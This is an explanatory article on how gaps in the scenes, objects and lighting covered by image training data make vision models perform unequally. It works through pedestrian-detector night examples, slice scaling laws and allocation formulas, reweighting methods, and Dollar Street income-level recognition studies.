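# Coverage gaps in visual training data: how missing scenes, objects, motion and lighting make vision models perform unequally

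## What a coverage gap is and how unequal performance is measured

A computer vision model is a program that takes in an image or video and outputs a prediction about what it shows. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Developers collect a large training set of example images, and people label each one with the right answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The developers then measure its performance on a test set of images they kept out of training. In classification, the model picks a label for a whole image, such as "bus" or "bicycle". In detection, it draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1.

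A coverage gap is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that occurs in use but is absent or rare in the training data. Some conditions will be rare or missing in any training set, because it can include only a tiny fraction of possible images. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite 10^400 as a conservative lower bound on the number of different 1200-by-1200-pixel images that a camera could take.

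Suppose a city mounts a camera above a pedestrian crossing and uses a detector to hold back traffic while anyone is still on the road. The developers trained the detector on street pictures, 95% of them taken in daylight. The crossing is open all night, so night is a likely coverage gap. The night pictures form a slice, a subset of the data that shares a condition or a group. A slice's share of the training set is its allocation, which *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) defines formally and distinguishes from prevalence, the slice's share of the population that the model will serve. A gap can remain even when the two match, because 5% of a small training set may be too few pictures to learn from.

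A dataset's size alone does not determine its coverage. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, from the documentation for the dataset-checking toolkit DataEval, compares 100,000 images taken in one place on a single afternoon with 5,000 images gathered deliberately across places, times and sensors. The smaller set may cover the conditions of use far better.

### Problems that resemble a coverage gap

Class imbalance means that some labels have more examples than others. If the crossing camera's training set has 100,000 cars and 2,000 cyclists, its labels are imbalanced regardless of lighting. A set with equal numbers of cars and cyclists can still have uneven coverage within a label if almost all the cyclists appear in daylight, and counting examples per label would not detect this.

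A misleading correlation is a different problem. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a classifier can score well by recognising the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how models fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and how a model may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In the crossing example, if every cyclist in the training pictures rode on a green-painted lane, the detector could learn to recognise the paint instead of the cyclists.

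Labels can also be wrong. If annotators overlook people in dark clothing in night pictures, the model learns to treat those people as background. Adding more night pictures with the same labeling errors would make this problem worse.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put most of these distinctions into one equation. They treat an image x as a combination of core features c, which make a cyclist a cyclist, and attributes a, such as darkness or green paint. The probability of a label y given the image is then

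P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

Class imbalance distorts the last factor, P(y), and a misleading correlation distorts the middle one, because the attribute appears with one label far more often than it should. Yang and colleagues also name "attribute imbalance", in which some attributes are much rarer than others, and "attribute generalization", in which an attribute never appears in training. Both are coverage gaps. The equation does not capture a shortage of examples, though. If night is equally rare for every label, the middle factor equals 1 and does not bias the model towards a wrong answer, but the model still has few examples from which to learn what a cyclist's core features look like in the dark.

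### Objects, scenes, motion and lighting

Most visual coverage gaps involve objects, scenes, motion or lighting. Objects vary by region. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are far more numerous and varied in China than in Germany, so a model trained only on German roads may struggle to recognise them. Scenes are the surroundings, including the region, type of road, weather, and structures such as tunnels and tollbooths. Motion includes the speed, direction and posture of moving things, as well as the movement of the camera. Lighting ranges from noon sun to street lamps. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (Loh and Chan, 2018) sorts low-light images into ten types, including twilight, a single visible lamp, and an object in shadow on a bright day.

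Some motion can be inferred from a still picture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used the angles of pedestrians' knees and hips to separate those who were probably walking from those who were probably standing. They also marked people seen from the side, who are typically crossing the vehicle's path.

A combination of conditions can be much rarer than any one of them. Suppose that 5% of the crossing camera's training pictures show night, 7% show rain and 2% show a wheelchair user, each independently of the others. A wheelchair user on a rainy night would then appear in only 7 of every 100,000 pictures. Someone who checks each condition separately would find examples of all three and might never notice how rare the combination is.

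### Why convenient collection leaves gaps

People gather the images that are easiest to get. Goldman and Tsotsos list several ways this skews a dataset. The top results of an image search are easy to download but may not represent the whole class. Volunteers who contribute photographs may differ from the population in location and wealth. Sunny pictures may be more likely to be included than dark ones.

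The websites that images come from also skew datasets. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that uploads to the photo-sharing site Flickr lean towards personal photos, landscapes and social occasions, and a dataset drawn only from Flickr will lean the same way. Few people upload dim pictures of ordinary places. Loh and Chan found that low-light images made up about 1.34% of PASCAL VOC, 0.23% of Microsoft COCO and 0.03% of ImageNet, three influential public collections. The counts are old, but the collections are still in use. For example, the general-purpose detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested in 2025 were trained on COCO.

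For convenience, vehicles that record driving data tend to drive where their makers are based. Of the 191 driving datasets in the 2024 survey, 40 came from the United States, 24 from Germany and 16 from China. The table below combines recording locations from *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) with lighting shares for the same datasets from *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024).

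| Dataset | Where the vehicles drove | Night share |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 0% |
| Waymo Open Dataset | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 9.9% |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 11.6% |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 14 European countries | 19.0% |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | 40.4% |

The spread in the last column suggests that the makers had considerable choice, and some now use it deliberately. The chip company NVIDIA has released driving video from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. For a separate set of about 3.1 million clips, described in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), its researchers sampled a larger archive to meet target shares for region, traffic density, speed, manoeuvre, road type, weather and lighting.

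Datasets collected for breadth can still have coverage gaps. Alam and colleagues searched YouTube for dashcam footage by city and country name, and their collection covers 238 countries and territories. However, 85.7% of its 82,484 uploads show only daytime driving. The United States supplies 29% of the hours, while Africa supplies 3%. Only 191 uploads, about 0.2% of the total, are from Africa and include any night footage. Audits of the origins of web photographs have found a similar geographic imbalance.

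### Measuring performance slice by slice

A detector can miss a person who is there, or draw a box where there is nobody. To count both errors, evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes that annotators drew. A common rule, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, follow, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts a match above 50%. A person with a matching box is a true positive (TP) and a person without one is a false negative (FN). Then

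miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

and recall, the share of people the detector does find, is 1 minus the miss rate.

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on how confident a detection has to be before it counts, so two miss rates are comparable only if they were measured at the same confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a pedestrian detector called ALFNet on European street images. It missed 7.17% of people when they kept every box and 60.62% when they kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.75.

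Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a confidence threshold. Evaluators rank all the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, record the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose a set of pictures contains four people, and the ranked boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct, with the fourth person never found. The shares at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed person counts as 0. In the simplest version of the measure, AP is the average of these four values, 0.69. Averaging AP over several classes or matching thresholds gives mean average precision (mAP).

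A performance gap is the difference in accuracy or error between two slices. Li and colleagues measured such gaps for eight pedestrian detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. The average miss rate rose from 17.24% by day to 33.20% at night for men, and from 17.32% to 36.57% for women. The gap between men and women therefore grew from 0.08 to 3.37 percentage points. AP would not have worked for comparing men and women because it also counts false detections. Evaluators can assign a false box in a night image to the night slice, but they can't assign a false box on a lamp post to either men or women, so studies of groups of people usually rely on miss rates.

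A single overall score can hide all of this. Rolf and colleagues write a model's total error as a weighted average of its errors on each group, with prevalence as the weights, and recall averages in the same way. Let the crossing camera find 95% of people by day and 60% at night, and let 95% of the people in the test set appear in day images:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

Overall recall is high, yet the detector misses people at night eight times as often as by day (40% against 5%). A team that tunes for overall recall also has little reason to improve detection at night, because one extra percentage point of daytime recall raises the total as much as 19 extra points at night. If the test set came from the same daytime collection as the training set and had no night images, the reported recall would be 95%.

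The usual remedy is to report worst-slice accuracy, the lowest score across all slices. For recall at the crossing, that is 60%. Yang and colleagues, who call the measure worst-group accuracy, warn against relying on it alone because they found that improving it can worsen other measures, such as the precision of the worst-served class. It also covers only slices that have been labelled, and scores from small slices are imprecise. Li and colleagues used night images from European cities that contained 68 labelled children and 4,165 adults. A miss rate of around 60% measured on 68 children has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way.

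### From conditions to people

Poor detection at night creates inequality when some people cross in the dark more often than others. Suppose an office worker makes 5% of their crossings in the dark and a night cleaner makes half of theirs. With the recall figures above, the detector misses the office worker on 6.75% of crossings and the cleaner on 22.5%, even though its recall in any given light is the same for both.

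Exposure to darkness does differ in this way. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that people in lower-income and minority communities often have less access to a car, may be more likely to work shifts, and more often live in places without safe provision for walking. Sanders and Schneider, in *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States*, analysed deaths from 2012 to 2017 and found that Black and Native American pedestrians were significantly more likely than white ones to have died in darkness. Black pedestrians die at a rate 118% higher than white pedestrians overall and 236% higher at night, according to the National Safety Council's *Disparities by Race or Ethnic Origin*. These figures cover road deaths in general and don't measure the part detectors played, but they do show who would be harmed most by a detector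 that fails after dark.

Unequal exposure is enough for such a detector to cause unequal harm, even if it does not respond to skin colour. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in average miss rate between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians, by day or at night, although earlier work that Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite did find lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

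Overall recall also depends on how much weight each slice gets. *Darkness and Death in the U.S.* reports that Americans in a 2016–17 national travel survey walked an average of 0.207 miles a day, only 0.015 miles (about 7%) of it between sunset and sunrise. But three in four of the more than 7,300 pedestrians who died in 2021 died during those hours, according to The New York Times' *Why Are So Many American Pedestrians Dying at Night?* (2023). Weighting day and night by their share of deaths would put the crossing camera's recall at about 69%.

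A model that learned household objects from photographs of wealthy homes may likewise fail in homes that look different. Researchers have measured this pattern with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes at many income levels.

### Why a performance gap does not prove a coverage gap

Some conditions are inherently harder. Low light narrows the range of brightness values inside a person's bounding box, and a distant person may shrink towards the limit of what the camera can resolve, as *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) explains. More training pictures cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded. The sensor may also change with the condition. The wildlife cameras in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) take colour pictures by day and mostly grey infrared ones at night, so a day-night comparison there also compares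 two kinds of image.

A difference in performance can have more than one cause. The eight detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians with age labels in the test images, and if they were as scarce in the training data, a coverage gap would be a likely cause. But children are also small, and Li and colleagues point out that detectors struggle with small boxes in general. We can't tell from the miss rates alone how much each factor contributes.

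Vision models sometimes perform worse on common cases than on less common ones. About three quarters of the pedestrians that Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined had straight elbows, yet the detectors were biased against them. Rarity cannot explain this bias unless the training images had a very different mix of postures.

Separating the causes requires a test that changes one thing at a time. At the crossing, the developers could replace some day pictures with night ones, keep the camera, labelling rules and total number of pictures the same, and retrain. If night recall then rises well above 60%, missing data was at least part of the problem.

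## How having few examples raises a model's error

A model usually does worse on a rare slice because the slice has little influence on training and contains few examples of whatever sets it apart from other slices. Developers can increase the slice's influence without collecting more data, but the model still has only those few examples to learn from.

### Little influence on training

Training adjusts a model step by step to lower its average loss, where the loss on a picture measures how far the prediction is from the label. Suppose that, with the crossing camera's 95% day and 5% night pictures, one possible adjustment would lower the loss by 0.01 on every day picture and raise it by 0.10 on every night picture. The average loss would change by

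0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.10 = −0.0045

The adjustment lowers the average error, so it counts as an improvement, even though it raises the error on a night picture ten times as much as it lowers the error on a day picture.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses* that a model trained this way tends to learn the majority first. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority part is small enough, almost any step that lowers the total also lowers the majority part, so training moves toward a solution that ignores the minority. A solution that fits everyone is close by, but the total loss is so flat between the two that training takes a long time to reach it. In one test, the minority made up about 3% of a set of small photographs. The researchers trained a network on the majority alone and then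 continued with all the images. The network needed another 469 passes through the data, on average, to settle, although its weights changed by only about 0.6%. Many developers train for a few hundred passes at most, so they could easily stop too early.

Rare classes follow the same pattern. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. The experiment tested class imbalance, but a rare slice within a class has equally little weight in the average loss.

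### Few examples of what sets the slice apart

Training a model for longer on the same pictures does not add information they lack. At night, a pedestrian may appear as a pair of legs in the headlights or as an outline against a shop window. A model trained on thousands of night pictures can learn the patterns that recur, but one trained on a few dozen may rely on coincidences, such as a van parked behind several of the pedestrians.

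Rolf and colleagues work through a case simple enough to solve exactly. The model has to predict a number, which is a weighted sum of d features plus a constant plus random noise. The weights are the same in every slice, but the constant differs. All n training examples help to estimate the weights, whereas only the n_g examples from slice g help to estimate that slice's constant. With ordinary least squares, the expected squared error on the slice is

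noise variance × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

The 1 stands for noise that no amount of data removes. The 1/n_g term is the error from estimating the slice's own constant, and the last term is the error from estimating the shared weights.

### The slice scaling law

Nobody can derive such a formula exactly for a large vision network. Rolf and colleagues instead assume that the error has a similar form, and then test the assumption on data:

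risk_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here risk_g is the expected error on slice g, n_g is the number of training examples from that slice, and n is the size of the whole training set. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training on many subsets of different sizes and mixtures. The formula applies only once a slice has some minimum number of examples.

The σ term is error that only examples from the slice itself can reduce, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks as those examples are added. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many examples if p is 0.5, and 32 times as many if p is 0.2.

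The τ term is the part of the error that examples from any slice can reduce. A model can learn what bicycles and crossings look like from daytime pictures, and much of that carries over to night. If the difference between slices didn't affect the task, σ would be zero and only the total number of examples would matter. τ would be zero if a team trained a separate model for each slice, because pictures from one slice wouldn't improve the model for another.

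The δ term is error that remains however large the training set becomes. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) analyses one source of this error, which it calls noise. It proves that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error on both unless it is given additional information or deliberately made less accurate than it could be. If an ordinary camera can't pick out a pedestrian in the dark, the remedy might be an infrared camera rather than more pictures from the ordinary one. Consistent labelling mistakes also add to δ.

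A coverage gap therefore raises error by making n_g small, while a harder condition raises σ_g or δ_g. Sensor limits and bad labels mostly raise δ_g. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure how error changes as they vary n_g and n.

### Finding the best allocation

Suppose the crossing camera's developers can afford 10,000 labelled images for a classifier that decides whether anyone is on the road. To isolate the effect of the number of images, we assume day and night are equally hard, with σ² = 3.6, p = 0.5, and τ and δ both zero. These values are close to Rolf and colleagues' estimates for photographs of animals, so they are only an illustration for street scenes. With 500 night images and 9,500 day images, the error is 3.6/√500 = 0.161 at night and 3.6/√9,500 = 0.037 by day.

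If 5% of use is at night, this allocation matches the share of night use exactly, but it does not give the lowest average error. Replacing one day image with a night image would lower night's contribution to the average error by about 4.4 times as much as it would raise day's contribution.

To find the best allocation, write γ_g for a slice's prevalence and α_g for its allocation, so that n_g = α_g n. The average error is the sum of γ_g × risk_g over all slices. The τ and δ terms do not depend on the allocation and drop out, which leaves the sum of γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p) to minimise. At the minimum, moving an image from one slice to another can bring no further gain, so the benefit of one more image must be equal everywhere. That benefit is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)). Setting it equal across slices and making the shares add up to 1 gives the formula in Rolf and colleagues:

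α_g* = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_h (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every slice h. In the example σ² cancels and 1/(p+1) is 2/3, so the best share of night images is

0.05^(2/3) / (0.05^(2/3) + 0.95^(2/3)) = 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.966) ≈ 12.3%

| Night images out of 10,000 | Night error | Day error | Average error (5% of use at night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (matches prevalence) | 0.161 | 0.037 | 0.0431 |
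| 1,232 (lowest average) | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.0417 |
| 5,000 (equal shares) | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.0509 |

Raising the share of night examples in the training data from 5% to 12.3% cuts night error by more than a third, adds only about 0.0015 to day error, and hardly changes average error. Equal shares of day and night examples give the lowest error on the worst-performing slice, but they raise average error.

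Under these assumptions, the best share is 12.3% whether the training set has ten thousand images or ten million. It does depend on why night is hard. If σ² were twice as large at night, the best share would rise to about 18%, but if δ were higher instead, it would stay at 12.3%, because extra images could not reduce that error. Rolf and colleagues also prove more generally that when σ is the same for every slice, any slice whose prevalence is at most 1 divided by the number of slices should get a share of the training set at least as large as its prevalence. Their formula assumes that all slices have the same exponent p, which their own experiments often contradict.

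### Tests on images

Rolf and colleagues designed their main image test so that class imbalance could not affect the results. They trained a network on small photographs of birds, horses, planes and cars to classify whether the subject moves by air or by land. Animals formed one group and vehicles the other, and half of each group moved by air, so changing the share of animals never changed the balance of labels. The researchers kept the training set at 10,000 images, tried 25 allocations from no animals to only animals, and repeated the test ten times. They set the prevalence of animals in the population at 10%. The average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

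In a second test, a network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Patients aged 55 or over made up 43% of the population, and overall performance dropped sharply when their share of the training images fell below 20%. In both tests, the overall error barely changed across the middle range of allocations, but the errors on individual groups could change considerably. A team can therefore often give a larger share of the training images to a group the model handles badly without raising the overall error much.

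The fitted constants differed greatly between the two tasks. For animals and vehicles, p was 0.47 and 0.54 and τ was close to zero, so pictures of one barely improved results on the other. For skin lesions, p was only 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones, so improvement would take very many extra images. Pictures of older patients seemed to help with younger patients, but not the reverse. Rolf and colleagues caution against relying on the exact values, because a range of parameters can fit the same data.

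One result does not fit the law, under which extra images can never raise the error. A study called SONIC supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in the full skin archive, and all of SONIC's images showed benign lesions. When the researchers removed SONIC, retrained the network and tested it on the other studies, the probability that it ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905. SONIC's photographs have colourful dots on them, so the network may have learned to treat the dots as a sign of a benign lesion.

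### Reweighting and group-robust training

A team that cannot collect more night pictures can give the existing ones more weight in training. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its slice's share of use divided by that slice's share of the training set. If night made up 5% of use but only 1% of the training set, the loss on each night picture would be multiplied by five. Importance sampling has the same aim but draws night pictures more often. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever slice has the highest loss.

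None of these methods adds a picture, real or generated. Counting 100 night pictures five times gives the right weight to night as a whole, but the result depends heavily on which 100 pictures the team has. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a given model, some other combination of weights and allocation estimates the same loss with less random variation, unless the weights already have one particular form.

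The image tests support this. Importance sampling and group DRO helped most when one slice had almost no images, and group DRO reduced slice errors more. It even reduced the overall error on skin lesions when older patients made up less than 20% of the training set. But both methods helped less than a good allocation of training images across slices, and they added little once the allocation was good.

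Reweighting is harder with large networks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that they can memorise the few examples of a rare slice and classify them almost perfectly in training while still relying on misleading cues. The training loss on that slice is then close to zero, so multiplying it by five changes little. Group DRO therefore needs regularisation to limit memorising. It also needs a slice label for every training and validation image. In the digit experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, weighting helped the network distinguish all four digits by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, however, weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution, so weighting helps most when training stops early.

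Developers who resample usually aim to give each slice of the data an equal share, which may not be the best target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 343 allocations on each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many unequal allocations matched or beat equal shares, even though the score gave every slice the same weight. The paper also derives a way to calculate which change in allocation should raise the score fastest, using estimates of how easily a model can tell each attribute apart.

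One test used composite pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Accuracy on the worst slice started at 38%. Repeating rare pictures until all slices had equal shares left it at 37%, while discarding common pictures raised it to 84%. When the slices were set to the calculated target shares instead of equal ones, repeating reached 54% and discarding reached 85%. Because discarding pictures helped so much, the main problem in this test was probably a misleading correlation between bird and background rather than a shortage of examples.

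### Estimating the allocation from a pilot sample

If the scaling law were reliable enough, a team could fit it to a small pilot set and use it to decide which images to buy. Rolf and colleagues tested this idea on book review ratings because that was their largest dataset. Their pilot set contained 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They trained models on many subsets, fitted the law, and chose the mix of genres with the lowest predicted worst-slice error. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix and compared them with sets that had equal shares of each genre or matched each genre's prevalence.

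Over ten trials, the calculated allocation had the lowest average worst-slice error at every size, without raising the overall error. But individual recommendations varied widely depending on which reviews were in the pilot set. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, while a direct search found that about 7% worked best. A team that ran a single pilot could have bought mostly the wrong data. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as one signal among many, especially when the new set will be much larger than the pilot.

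### Slices that do not need their own examples

More examples from a slice do not always improve a model's performance on it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They first trained a model on a random sample of each dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sets of fixed size. For each attribute, such as sex or the angle of an X-ray, they varied one slice's share of these sets from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

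For each attribute, the researchers fitted a straight line relating accuracy on a slice to that slice's share of the fine-tuning examples. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy on the slice is about 10 percentage points higher when every fine-tuning example comes from it than when none does. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of the average slopes for image attributes when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

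| Dataset | Attribute that defines the two slices | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 0.129 |
| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 0.082 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| Chest X-rays | Age under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions | Random split, as a control | −0.010 |

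The X-ray model performed about equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. However, the initial random sample had already contained both age groups, so the model might have performed worse if it had never been trained on older patients. The allocation had a much larger effect when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch. The loss then changed up to ten times as steeply as when they retrained only the last layer, though the differences between attributes remained.

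Alloula and colleagues then tested whether some slices benefit more than others because they are rare in the initial data, because the initial model does badly on them, or because their labels are imbalanced. None of these three common explanations held in every dataset. For instance, X-rays of patients with support devices made up only 23% of the data, yet the error on them did not fall when their allocation rose. Two of the three factors did correlate strongly with the results for online comments, so the explanations sometimes fit but are unreliable as general rules.

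These results are compatible with the scaling law. A slice that gains nothing from its own examples has a σ close to zero, so the allocation does not matter. But the law cannot predict which slices will behave this way, and it is hard to fit to them. When Alloula and colleagues fitted it to X-rays, they estimated σ for one gender at 278, with a standard deviation of 647.

### The latent separation hypothesis

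Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of having few examples from a slice depends on the model's embeddings. If a model represents sick patients from two slices similarly, and does the same for healthy patients, then what it learns from one slice should carry over to the other. If it represents them differently, it needs examples from both. They call this the latent separation hypothesis.

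They measure separation with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They compare only examples with the same label, so that differences in disease rates do not count as separation.

The clearest example is a task in which a model classified digits as odd or even. Half the digits were red and half were green. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the embeddings of red and green digits overlapped. Those of low and high digits were about twice as far apart, because a model has to recognise a 7 in some way before it can classify it as odd. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many of them were in the fine-tuning set, while accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when they were missing. On the real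 datasets, greater separation also correlated with greater sensitivity to allocation, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers trained whole networks.

They also prove a theorem about a simpler situation. A network's embeddings are fixed, and two teams each train a new last layer for a yes-or-no task, using datasets that differ only in allocation. If the total variation distance between the two slices is at most ε for each label, then for either slice

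difference in slice accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

A last layer divides the space of possible embeddings into a "yes" region and a "no" region, and its accuracy on a slice is the share of that slice's examples in the correct region. When the slices have nearly the same distribution, each region contains nearly the same share of each slice, so accuracy on either slice is within ε of overall accuracy. This holds for both last layers, so their accuracies on a slice can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by one percentage point, the two accuracies on a slice can differ by at most five points.

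The theorem shows that low separation limits the effect of allocation. High separation (a large ε) only loosens that limit, so allocation may still have little effect. The theorem does not cover training that changes the embeddings, but Alloula and colleagues found that separation stayed about the same when they fine-tuned whole networks.

The limits were also loose in practice. Most were between 0 and 0.25, and those for skin lesions were above 0.5, while the largest slope for real images with a retrained last layer was 0.020. The estimates of ε are uncertain too. The researchers averaged the separation along individual embedding coordinates, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of coordinates. Small samples raise the estimate, and even random halves of the skin dataset had a distance above 0.25.

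To test whether separation causes sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray model with a penalty that pulled the embeddings of frontal and side views together. Average separation fell by about 13%, and the slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a less accurate model might respond less to allocation for other reasons. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

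Measuring how strongly a model's embeddings separate groups of images may still help a team decide where to spend its money. In two X-ray models, each trained elsewhere on more than a million images, scanner type and viewing angle separated the embeddings more than gender or race did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by scanner or angle raised average slice accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference. Lighting also changes the image, so it may behave more like viewing angle than like gender, but none of these experiments used street scenes. The groupings were also coarse, so a model that is insensitive to the split between white and non-white patients could still need more examples from a particular ethnic group.

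## Missing objects and scenes

A training set can contain thousands of images for a label and still leave out much of what the label covers. "Roof" includes clay tiles, thatch and corrugated iron, and "stove" includes a gas hob and a pot over an open fire. If a model's embeddings of tiled and thatched roofs lie far apart, training on one will do little to help it recognise the other.

A model can fail to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting, such as a cow on a beach. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of toothbrushes in bathrooms may not recognise one in a home without a bathroom. The model lacks pictures of ordinary toothbrushes in other rooms, so adding pictures of unusual toothbrushes would not fix this.

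### Household objects across incomes

Much of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, a photo collection that the nonprofit Gapminder maintains to show how families live at different income levels. Photographers took pictures of the same everyday things, such as soap, beds and stoves, in homes around the world. Each picture is labelled with the country and the household's monthly income, which Gapminder estimates from what the household consumes over a year. The version described in *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) has 38,479 images from 63 countries, with monthly incomes from $26.90 to $19,671.

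*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) was the first well-known test of recognition systems on these photographs. It used pictures from 264 homes in 54 countries and dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes. It tested five commercial services, run by Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one research model. Each system gave its five most likely labels for a photograph, and annotators judged whether any of them matched the object.

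All six systems did better on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was also 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. These figures describe the systems only as they were in early 2019, and the services have changed since.

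Two photographs of soap illustrate both mechanisms. One came from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month, and all six systems labelled it as food, including cheese, bread and a burger. The other came from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month. Most guesses for that photograph were other bathroom items, such as a sink or a faucet, and one system labelled it "soap dispenser". The systems mostly got the British soap wrong too, but the room around it brought their guesses closer.

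DeVries and colleagues suggest two reasons why training sets lack such objects. The large public collections contain few pictures, relative to population, from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and the people who built them usually searched the web in English. When the researchers searched Flickr for several nouns in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. A search for "wedding" in English is unlikely to return many Indian weddings, and some household items have no English name to search for.

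Some of the measured gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean the pots in which a poor household keeps things cool. A system that correctly answers "pot" is then marked wrong. The annotators who judged the answers also all lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues thought this had little effect.

The number of homes also matters because photographs from one home tend to look alike, so 100 pictures from a single household contain much less information than 100 from different households. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) therefore calculates accuracy for each of 289 households, then averages the results. Even so, a result for one region and income level may depend on only a few dozen homes.

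### Texture, occlusion and darker light

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) had people annotate about 14,000 Dollar Street images to find out which visual differences are associated with recognition errors (*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*). For each class, such as sofas, they chose three reference images. Annotators compared every other image in the class with these three and marked what set it apart, using a list of sixteen factors that included pose, background, colour, shape, texture, size, lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object). On average, they marked 3.2 factors per image.

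Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The main exception was texture, which annotators marked for 10.2% of images from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

The researchers also measured how much each class changed with income by comparing its mix of factors in low-income and high-income homes. Roofs, ceilings and floors were among the classes that changed most, while pens and phones hardly changed between middle and high incomes. Stoves were among the most similar classes between Asia and Africa, but a model may still fail to recognise them if stoves in both regions differ from the ones in its training set.

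Gustafson and colleagues then tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP produces embeddings of both images and text, so it can classify a photograph by finding the class names with the closest embeddings. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. Accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Most of the other models they tested had similar drops, despite different designs and training methods. The quarter of classes that changed most with income lost three times as much accuracy as the quarter that changed least.

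To link individual factors to mistakes, the study uses an error ratio:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

Suppose annotators marked texture on 10% of a set of images, and on 27% of the images the model got wrong. The error ratio is then (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.7. A ratio of 0 means the factor is equally common among errors and among all images, and a negative ratio means it is rarer among errors.

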